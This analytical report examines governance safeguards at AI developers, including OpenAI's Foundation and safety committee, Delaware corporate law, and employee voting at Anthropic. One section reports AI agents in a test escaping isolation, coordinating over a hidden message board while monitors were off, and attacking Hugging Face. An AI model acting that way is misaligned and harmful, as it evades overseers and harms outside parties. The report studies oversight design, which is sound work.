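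The agreements also require the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in Class N's rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

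The company also had to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its corporate charter. The OpenAI Charter's most unusual principle is a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. *Not For Private Gain* notes that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

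### Two boards with almost the same members

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards hear about problems directly and can find out what the company is doing without a formal request. Anthropic's trustees, who are not on its board, need more effort to get information.

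The overlap between the two boards becomes a problem when the Foundation needs to act against the company. If six of the eleven Foundation directors wanted to remove the company's board for recklessness, at least four of the six would be voting to remove a board they sat on. The agreements require dual directors to attend yearly training on their duties to each organisation. The company's own compliance chief provides part of that training, which is an odd choice for teaching directors when to oppose the company.

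Many of the directors also have business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with plans for a stock-market listing. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the Foundation's board, it counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

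Dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, has also become harder. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the agreement of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this finding to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so removing him takes six of the other eight votes, and three directors can block it.

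The Foundation offers a way around this. If its board decides by simple majority, its two directors who are not on the company's board would need only four of the dual directors to join them in replacing the company directors who were protecting the chief executive. The additional outsider on the Foundation's board therefore makes more difference than we would expect from one seat in eleven.

Both states wanted such an outsider by late October 2026, one year after the recapitalisation. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, but he is only a non-voting observer at the company. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he can judge a technical safety report for himself.

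Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board. California requires at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone who is a director at the deadline, but not if it means the people who were directors when the agreement was signed. Under the second reading, one of those directors had to leave the company's board. OpenAI's own description supports that reading, since OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

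The stricter reading would have left eight dual directors instead of nine, still a large majority. A better clause would require most of the Foundation's directors, and every member of the SSC, to have no seat on the company's board. The agreements impose that condition only on the SSC's chair.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he writes that joining the board is not an endorsement of the company's safety practices. He also works at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations to avoid a conflict of interest. His role on the SSC therefore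 leaves the government with less of his help.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He told the court that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

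This is better evidence than anything public about Anthropic's trust, which has appointed directors but is not known to have delayed a release. How much better depends on details that Kolter's testimony leaves out. A three-month delay of a flagship model would show that the committee can impose real costs on the business, whereas a three-day delay to finish paperwork would show very little and would also explain why nobody objected.

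The committee seems to have few people to help it. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found several who worked on grants but no sign of anyone assigned to oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. When asked at the trial about safety researchers at the nonprofit, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

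The Foundation can afford staff for the SSC. In March, it said that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and a staff of testers and lawyers costing $20 million would take at most 2% of that. The company must also supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what that is. If the SSC lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on them.

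### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was a much harder test of the Foundation's oversight than a disputed release would have been. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the following sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, independent investigations and press reports.

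- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the message board in the process, and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
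- Over a weekend in mid-July, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
- OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly.

The SSC's best-known power, over releases, did not help here because the harm came from a test inside the company. The committee's wider authority covers model development, so it could have required OpenAI to monitor the agents during these evaluations. OpenAI has admitted that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these agents.

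The committee could use that authority only if it knew there was a problem, and nobody has said publicly whether it did. Under the California agreement, Kolter receives whatever the company regularly sends its board, plus any other safety information the board gets. If engineers treat an odd message board as a technical nuisance and never report it to the directors, the company need not tell him either. If the responders' findings of 27 June had gone straight to the SSC, it would have had about two weeks to stop the evaluation.

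Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That rating seems hard to support. The rule limits what directors may consider, but the people who decided that the evaluation could continue appear to have been engineers, and their mistake may have had nothing to do with shareholders' interests. The coalition has a stronger case that the attack was foreseeable and that the SSC may lack the resources to catch such problems. Its ratings come from a well-informed opponent of the restructuring.

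In its public response, OpenAI described the incident as a potential loss-of-control "warning shot" and said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August, it paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security standards, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and four days later designated its next model, Astra, as having critical cyber capabilities.

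The coalition replied that the framework was supposed to contain safeguards for such models before one existed. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, so it did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI can be fined for breaking a newer policy, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. But that policy mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and would have had little bearing on a failure during internal testing.

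OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the news site TechCrunch. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about how he viewed the company's approach to safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee examined Astra thoroughly and imposed strict conditions or approved what it was given.

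A designer should require staff to report every escape from a test environment directly to the committee within a day, and should let the committee suspend internal training and testing as well as releases. The reporting rule would produce false alarms, perhaps dozens a year, so the committee would need full-time staff to sort them.

### Reports, a lawsuit and a listing

In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with another eight, usually because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated the other seven as uncertain, partly met, not yet due or possibly broken. The agreements give the attorneys general far more information than the public gets.

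The main exception is supposed to be a fully public report, at least once a year, on the company's progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published one when the coalition finished its review, some weeks before the first anniversary of the restructuring. The California agreement sets no exact date for the report and does not require it to cover the SSC, so a report on medical breakthroughs and charitable grants could comply without mentioning any delayed models. The coalition wants OpenAI to disclose when the SSC has used its powers, what staff it has, and how it learned of the incidents that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

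The public has learned more from Musk's lawsuit than from any report so far, since Kolter's account of the delays and the rule on dismissing the chief executive came out through the trial. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its public mission by becoming a for-profit business, but he lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). His defeat leaves the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to hold the Foundation to its promises.

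Their next test will probably be OpenAI's stock-market listing. The company filed preliminary papers in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and plans to list in 2027, according to AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*. The filing is confidential, so the public cannot learn from it what would happen to Class N. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contract would survive.

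Investors cannot take Class N away from the Foundation without its consent. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock. Most of that board's members would also be directors of the company while it was trying to attract buyers for its shares. If underwriters said that the listing would raise more money with a weaker Class N, those directors would represent both sides of the negotiation. The 21 days' notice would give the attorneys general time to study the change and, if necessary, go to court. The Foundation could also require the consent of Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who are not on the company's board, for any such change.

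A listing would also subject OpenAI to stock-exchange rules. OpenAI might qualify for the controlled-company exemption that Anthropic uses, but it has promised both states that only independent directors will sit on its nominating, pay and audit committees. It would have to explain Class N to investors in its prospectus, which may also give the public the first detailed account of what the SSC can approve and what it can only ask about.

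## Protecting the arrangement from investors, buyers and founders

The OpenAI Foundation can refuse to give up its Class N stock, but a holder can keep its shares and still lose its influence if the company rewrites the rights attached to them or moves its business somewhere those rights do not apply. Investors may want such changes for higher returns, a buyer may want full control, and founders may change their minds about the limits they accepted.

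### Six routes and the votes they need

The table gives the default rules for a Delaware company. A charter can demand more. "All votes" includes those that shareholders do not cast.

| Route | Legal step | Default shareholder vote | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | Board proposes new text | Majority of all votes, plus a majority of any class the change harms | Since 2023, a majority of votes cast is enough for some amendments |
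| Loss of PBC status | Charter amendment or merger | Majority of all votes | Two-thirds before 2020 |
| Merger | Board approves a merger agreement | Majority of all votes | None |
| Move to another state | Board approves a conversion | Majority of all votes | Before 2022, every shareholder had to agree |
| Transfer of assets | Board approves a sale | Majority of all votes for a sale of nearly everything, none for smaller sales | Since 2023, no vote when lenders seize pledged assets |
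| Holder stops using its powers | None | None | None |

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) cut the vote required to become a PBC, or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a simple majority, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. In a company with 10 billion votes, investors who want to drop the status now need just over 5 billion instead of about 6.7 billion. A holder with 50.1% of the votes, such as Anthropic's Founder LLC, could supply that majority alone unless the charter requires more.

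The National Law Review's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Amendments to DGCL* (2023) notes that the 2023 change covers only certain amendments. The important one for a public-interest holder lets a listed company increase the number of shares it may issue. If shareholders cast 70% of all votes, holders of just over 35% can now approve the increase. This makes it easier to dilute a holder that has a fixed number of votes.

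The board has to approve most of these steps before shareholders vote, so a trust that elects most of the directors has an early chance to stop them. The trust should not rely on that alone, because the directors it elects may disagree with it. A merger can also cancel the trust's class of shares or exchange it for a weaker one without triggering the class vote on harmful amendments, unless the charter extends that vote to changes made through a merger.

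Lenders can also take control of a company without merging with it. In early 2025, MPower Financing, a PBC, was close to a deadline to meet its debt terms. Two lenders that already owned about 25% of its stock offered new financing that would let them convert debt into shares at a steep discount and end up with nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted, although other shareholders objected and called for a vote. A deal on that scale would have cut a 51% voting stake held through ordinary shares to about 10%, but it would not have removed a right to elect particular directors.

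The other shareholders sued and lost. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026), the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have the usual duty to seek the best price when control of a company changes hands. This lets a PBC's board reject a high bid from a reckless buyer. It also gives directors more room to accept a low bid from a buyer who promises to respect the mission but later breaks that promise.

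### DeepMind: bargaining after the sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which cited an account in the magazine *1843*. The agreement reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, but DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members.

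DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence, proposing several options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, as Singh reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). DeepMind's work would instead go to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* reports that the negotiations lasted two years.

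Google's acquisition of DeepMind is the merger route in its simplest form. Once Google owned DeepMind, the founders could ask for a different structure but had no shareholder vote to force one. They had much more bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused it. They reportedly obtained an agreement then, but, as is common in contracts between a parent and its subsidiary, the parent could choose the managers who would have to enforce it. A safer contract would have given an independent charity its own right to sue.

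The text of DeepMind's agreement is secret and the public accounts of it are second-hand, so the agreement may have been stronger than it looks. But the general lesson is that a developer's founders should settle the structure before they sell. Doing so will lower the price and may prevent a sale, because a buyer that expects to spend billions on research will want to control the results.

### xAI: dropping the public purpose

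Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to a Delaware PBC. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Delaware does not require either by default.

xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* attributes the finding to CNBC, which reported it from state records the following year. Even xAI's lawyers seem to have missed the change, since they still described the company as a PBC in a lawsuit in May 2025. xAI did not restore the status when it merged with Musk's social network, X, and SpaceX later absorbed the combined business.

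xAI therefore shows the loss of benefit status followed by a merger. When the status ended, so did the legal requirement for an outside assessment. Musk has had more than 80% of SpaceX's votes since its 2026 listing, so other shareholders cannot restore a public purpose without him.

A supermajority requirement would not help much in a company like this. Musk's votes at SpaceX would meet a two-thirds or even a 75% threshold alone. When one founder dominates the vote, only a class of shares the founder does not control, or a requirement for an outside body's consent, can prevent such a change. The charter should also require the company to announce any proposal to drop its status at least 60 days before the change takes effect.

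### Ben & Jerry's: powers without the right to sue

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had much stronger written protections, but its independent directors still lost their seats. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. According to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, directors who chose one another held nine of the 11 seats, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

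The merger agreement allowed Unilever to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying that Unilever could not "run out the clock" on this arrangement.

For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. The relationship broke down in 2021, when the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. The board sued, and the two settled that December.

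The directors and Unilever were back in court in November 2024. The directors alleged that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who worked with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within about ten days, Magnum adopted new rules on who could sit on Ben & Jerry's independent board, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the board's eight members, including those three, were gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

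The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which depends on the company for money, joined the lawsuit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped the foundation's funding. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

On 21 August, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The agreement gave a complete list of the board's powers, which did not include suing for the company, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports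 that the directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and that claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement continue.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. The company says the appointments follow the merger agreement, but co-founder Ben Cohen argues that they were improper (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October, Cohen and fellow co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a deal to move the company into an employee stock ownership plan. Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is not for sale. Cohen said all he could do was try to build public pressure on Magnum (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*).

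The dispute is mainly an example of the amendment route, though Magnum amended the bylaws rather than the charter. The merger agreement restricted the removal of directors, but Magnum changed the rules on who could serve. The former directors argue that this amounted to removal, and they may still win on that point. Even if they do, new directors have already been making decisions. A drafter should require the holder's consent to any change in eligibility, term limits or quorum, and should bar new limits from applying to sitting directors.

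The board's larger problem was that it had broad duties but no clear right to go to court on the company's behalf. An AI developer's trust or foundation needs to be a party to the contract that protects it, with an express right to sue in its own name and enough money to do so. It should also be able to ask a court to keep its existing members in place until the case ends.

### Protections and what they cost

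A separate class vote is the best protection against charter and bylaw amendments, because the holder can block them however many votes everyone else has. But the holder can also block a harmless change, or demand something unrelated in return for agreeing. Limiting the vote to a list of clauses reduces this problem. The list must include the clause that creates the class vote, and it should cover changes made through mergers.

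A supermajority requirement makes sense for giving up PBC status, because it restores the protection that Delaware removed in 2020. Under Delaware law, a company can repeal such a requirement only by the same supermajority. If the threshold is two-thirds of all votes and shareholders cast only 75% of them, a proposal needs support from 89% of the votes cast. The requirement can also block good proposals, and an investor with a third of the votes can do so alone.

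Requiring an outside body's consent works well for mergers and moves to another state, which are rare and usually allow time for review. The attorneys general already have a form of this at OpenAI, where the Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. A full right of consent would be stronger but slower, and an elected official might use it to keep jobs in the state. A company running out of money could fail while it waits, so the charter should set a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

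Rights in a company's charter do not follow its assets to another company. A developer could sell or license its best models to a new company and leave the trust in charge of a company with little of value. A contract can prevent this by forbidding any transfer of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, unless the recipient accepts the same oversight. The restriction should apply to lenders too. They will probably charge higher interest because they could not sell the weights freely if the developer defaulted.

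The last route, a holder that stops using its powers, needs a different kind of protection because nobody is attacking the arrangement. Automatic expiry can help if it removes the trustees but leaves the powers in place. A trustee's term could end after six months without attending a meeting, and a court could replace the whole group if it published no account of its work for two years. Some trustees would respond by attending meetings and writing reports but doing little else.

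### A holder that nobody can correct

These protections make any holder harder to weaken, including a bad one. Fried and Reiter argue that people who guard a company's mission may do too much if investors cannot remove them, harming both the investors and the mission. They think this danger has received too little attention, since the usual worry is that the guardians will give in to investors.

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. The board's 2021 decision to end the sales led to boycotts, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute ended with a permanent right to continue the sales. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a similar case, because it nearly destroyed the company and ended with his return and the departure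 of most of the board.

Their warning is useful, but the evidence is thin. They know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, including Anthropic, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever's market value also fell for reasons unrelated to ice cream, including its failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. At OpenAI, the directors backed down after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which suggests that they had too little practical power as well as too much formal power.

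The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a vague purpose can lead to disputes over what it covers. The board considered its decision part of the social mission, but Fried and Reiter reply that the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and charity, and that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". An AI developer's trust could have a similar dispute over whether its purpose includes, say, refusing to sell models to a government it dislikes. If the trust exists to prevent severe harm, its founding document should define that harm and leave other political questions to the company.

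Someone must also be able to remove the holder's members for misconduct. Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they discredited her for supporting Palestinian rights. The merger agreement let only her fellow independent directors request her removal, so an owner would have had reason to rewrite the rules whether it had a genuine complaint or wanted to silence her.

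Anthropic lets a supermajority override its trust. Fried and Reiter think this may have helped the company avoid a similar crisis, but they accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. It would be better to make individual trustees removable without weakening the trust. The company could bring evidence of a trustee's misconduct to a court, which could remove the trustee. The other trustees or an outside body would then choose the replacement. Investors would have a way to remove an abusive trustee but would not gain a seat by doing so.

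A design that turns out to be wrong is harder to deal with than misconduct. In 2025, it was reasonable to think that the most important power of OpenAI's safety committee was the power to stop a release. A year later, the worst incident came from an internal test rather than a release. A structure that nobody can change would preserve mistakes like that, which is a strong argument for planned reviews.

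A charter could require a review of the arrangement every five years, and another within three months of any serious incident. Neither the company nor the holder should choose the reviewers alone, and the review should not coincide with a funding round or a listing, when investors have the most influence. If the reviewers recommend nothing, or the parties cannot agree, the existing powers should continue.

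The rules could make it harder to remove the holder's powers after a review than to add to them. The board and the holder could together add a power, such as the right to suspend internal tests. To remove one, they would also need an outside body's consent and then have to wait a year. That wait would make the removal much less useful to anyone who wanted it for a deal already under negotiation. Investors would object, with some justification, that the holder's powers could only grow. The charter could address this by limiting in advance how long the holder can delay a release and which decisions its powers can cover.

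## Putting shares and votes in employees' hands

Magnum emptied most of the independent seats on Ben & Jerry's board in about two months, but a developer's workforce is much harder to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, and some of them would know about a failed safety test before any trustee did. Their power to respond as owners depends on who votes their shares.

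### Five vehicles

| Vehicle | Who casts the votes | Who gets the money | Suits staff with large option holdings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held directly | Each employee | Each employee | Yes, but each sale gives up votes |
| Employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) | Employees or the plan's trustee, depending on the matter | Employees, mostly after they leave | No |
| Employee ownership trust (EOT) | The trustees | Employees as a group | No |
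| Voting trust or proxy pool | A trustee or proxy holder, under the pool's rules | Each employee | Yes, if enough of them join |
| Vote-only shares | Each employee | Nobody | Yes |

Employees of AI developers usually own their equity directly, but they have fewer votes than their wealth suggests, because a stock option has no vote until its owner exercises it and receives the share. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, is an extreme case. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that his stake counts as about 9.5 million shares, but he owns only 153,960 outright and the rest are options. At the 20 November closing price, the stake was worth about $840 million before the cost of exercising the options, and he could vote less than 2% of it.

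An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a US retirement plan that holds the employer's shares in trust and gradually allocates them to employees' accounts. At a listed company, federal tax law lets employees direct the votes on their allocated shares on every matter that goes to shareholders. At an unlisted company, they have that right only for mergers, liquidations, sales of substantially all of a business's assets and a few similar transactions. For those matters, the plan may instead give each employee one vote and have the trustee vote all of the plan's shares in proportion to the result. The trustee decides how to vote the shares on everything else, including board elections, unless the plan gives employees more voting rights.

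The trustee also votes the shares that the plan has not yet allocated. Suppose an ESOP at a listed company borrows money to buy 100 million shares and allocates 10 million a year as the company repays the loan. After two years, employees direct the votes on 20 million shares and the trustee votes the other 80 million. Some plans require the trustee to vote the unallocated shares in the same proportions as the employees vote theirs.

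The company's board usually appoints the trustee, who must act solely for the plan's members. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that this duty concerns their financial benefits. A trustee who used the votes to delay a profitable model for the public's sake would therefore risk a lawsuit.

An ESOP would also be far too small for a company like Anthropic. In 2026, US law generally caps total yearly additions to an employee's accounts in such plans at $72,000. If Anthropic gave all 5,300 employees that much stock, the plan would grow by about $380 million a year, or 0.025% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and would take about 40 years to reach 1%. Borrowing to buy a large block at the start would not help, because contributions of that size could never repay the loan. ESOPs work better at established companies with modest valuations and an owner who is ready to sell.

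An employee ownership trust (EOT) holds shares for the workforce collectively, with no individual accounts. Britain has encouraged EOTs with tax relief since 2014. The trustees cast all the votes, and employees have a say only if the trust's founding document gives them one, for example by letting them elect some of the trustees or vote on a sale of the company. Employees who leave take no shares with them, so the trust keeps its votes even if the entire workforce changes.

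That permanence is attractive, but the British tax relief requires the trust to hold a controlling interest, which would be unaffordable at a company of Anthropic's size. An American company can set up a similar trust with a smaller stake, though without the relief. If the trust replaced individual stock awards, the company would still have trouble recruiting engineers who can get options worth millions elsewhere, because it would offer them only a share in a collective bonus.

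### Anthropic's Class E

Anthropic's vote-only Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders, avoid these problems because they don't change the employees' ordinary stock. Anthropic's management proposed the class, not its staff. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would get tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

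The prospectus that followed gave Class E votes on limited matters, NDTV Profit reports. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these votes as "specified protections". The most important is the vote on overriding the trust. If the founders need the employees' support to override it, as thezvi reads the prospectus, Class E is a check on the founders as well as a danger to the trustees.

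These votes are very unequal because they depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. If an early engineer has pledged a million shares and 1,000 newer colleagues have pledged 500 each, the engineer has twice as many votes as all of those colleagues combined.

Because a pledge is costly, this formula gives more weight to people who have shown that they care about something besides their own wealth. But the people with the most stock to pledge are mostly early employees, who may be the founders' closest colleagues. A recent hire who runs safety tests and has a mortgage may have almost no say. Capping each person at, say, 1% of the class's votes could limit this effect while keeping the link to giving.

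Anyone relying on Class E should check how the charter defines the majority needed for an override. Suppose the class has 400 million votes and employees cast only half of them. The founders would need just over 100 million votes if the charter requires a majority of votes cast, but more than 200 million if it requires a majority of all votes in the class. Under the second rule, every employee who doesn't vote helps the trust.

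The terms for employees who leave matter almost as much. If they lose their votes when they leave, management could change the result of a vote by dismissing a few people with large pledges or paying them to go. If they keep their votes forever, people working for a competitor could help decide the trust's future. A reasonable compromise would let them keep their votes for a year or until any dispute that began before they left has ended, whichever is later.

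Class E also expires when the founders' share does. That makes some sense if the class is meant to decide disputes between the founders and the trust, but it means employees lose their special votes just as investors gain control of the general vote. A designer who wanted employees to have a lasting voice would give their class a later end date or none at all.

### Pooling votes at a listed company

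Employees who want more than the company offers can pool the votes on their ordinary shares. The following example is invented, but it uses Anthropic's share structure. Employees own 15% of Class A, and 40% of those shares join the pool. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so the pool has

0.15 × 0.40 × 0.499 = 0.030, or about 3.0% of the general vote.

The founders' reported holdings imply that Class A has roughly 7.5 billion shares. The pool would then contain about 450 million shares, worth about $40 billion at the 20 November price.

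The organisers first have to decide who can join the pool. Senior managers would bring a lot of shares, but they could also turn the pool into another source of votes for management. The safest rule is probably to exclude executives and anyone who reports directly to them. Members should also agree which matters the pool covers. A pool that votes together only on changes to the trust, the board and the company's public benefit status will attract people who would not let their colleagues vote their shares on everything.

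The pool then needs a voting rule. One vote per share would let the largest shareholders dominate, but they may refuse to join under one vote per member, which would give someone with 100 shares as much say as someone with a million. As a compromise, the pool could give each member votes equal to the square root of their shares, so a member with 100 times as many shares as another would have 10 times as many votes. An outside firm should run the votes by secret ballot, since every member's pay and promotion depend on the company.

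The agreement also needs rules for leaving the pool. If members can withdraw at any time, management can persuade them to leave in the week before a vote. The agreement could let them withdraw once a year, but never between the announcement of a shareholders' meeting and the meeting. There is good reason to keep former employees in the pool, because they can vote without worrying about their jobs, but the agreement might exclude those who join a competitor.

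US securities law treats shareholders who agree to vote together as a group and adds up their holdings. A group with more than 5% of a listed class of voting stock must file a public disclosure, normally within five business days. The threshold applies to the class, so the pool in the example would have to file because it has 6% of Class A, even though it has only 3.0% of the general vote.

Members could not avoid this by pooling only half of their shares, because the group's total includes all the shares its members own and any they could acquire by exercising options within 60 days. If Rao joined such a group, he would add about 9.5 million shares to the total that triggers disclosure but give the group only 153,960 votes.

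The filing normally identifies the members and their holdings, explains the group's purpose and includes its agreement. Investors who do not aim to influence control of the company can file a shorter form, but a pool formed to affect who sits on the board probably could not. Some employees will not want their employer to see their names in the filing. The organisers could cap the pool just below 5%, counting options and shares held outside the pool. If a group passes 10%, each member must report trades publicly and hand over any profit from buying and selling the stock within six months.

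Recruiting members is also regulated. Anyone who asks a listed company's shareholders for authority to vote their shares must normally file a proxy statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and send it to those shareholders. One exemption covers approaches to no more than ten people, which is too few for a staff pool. Another covers many people who argue for a position without asking for anyone's proxy. A voting trust may also need to register the certificates it gives members in exchange for their shares, because those certificates are securities.

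The proxy rules generally do not apply until a company registers its shares with the SEC, so employees can organise a pool more easily before a stock-market listing. Anthropic's employees have missed that chance, but OpenAI's still have it if the company lists in 2027 as planned. After the listing, the pool's members would need to disclose it if it had more than 5% of a voting class.

Insider trading is the easiest risk to overlook. The rules concern buying and selling, so an employee can lawfully vote using confidential information. But if an engineer tells a pool meeting that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment, the engineer may have broken a duty of confidentiality, and any member who sells shares before the news is public may have broken the law. The pool could elect a committee of five to handle sensitive information, whose members would stop trading. Everyone else would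 vote on public information and the committee's recommendation, and could sell shares under a plan set up before they knew anything confidential.

### What a veto adds

An employee pool with 3.0% of the general vote cannot outvote a founders' company with 50.1%. Even if every employee joined, the pool would have only about 7.5%. It has more influence if the founders cannot agree and their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, because the result then depends on Class A alone. If 70% of Class A votes are cast, the pool's 6% of Class A would make up about 8.6% of them.

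The pool could also use rights that do not depend on winning votes. A few long-serving employees could easily put together the $2 million of stock (about 22,500 shares at the 20 November price) needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Employees can also threaten to resign. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 when they pressed for Sam Altman's return.

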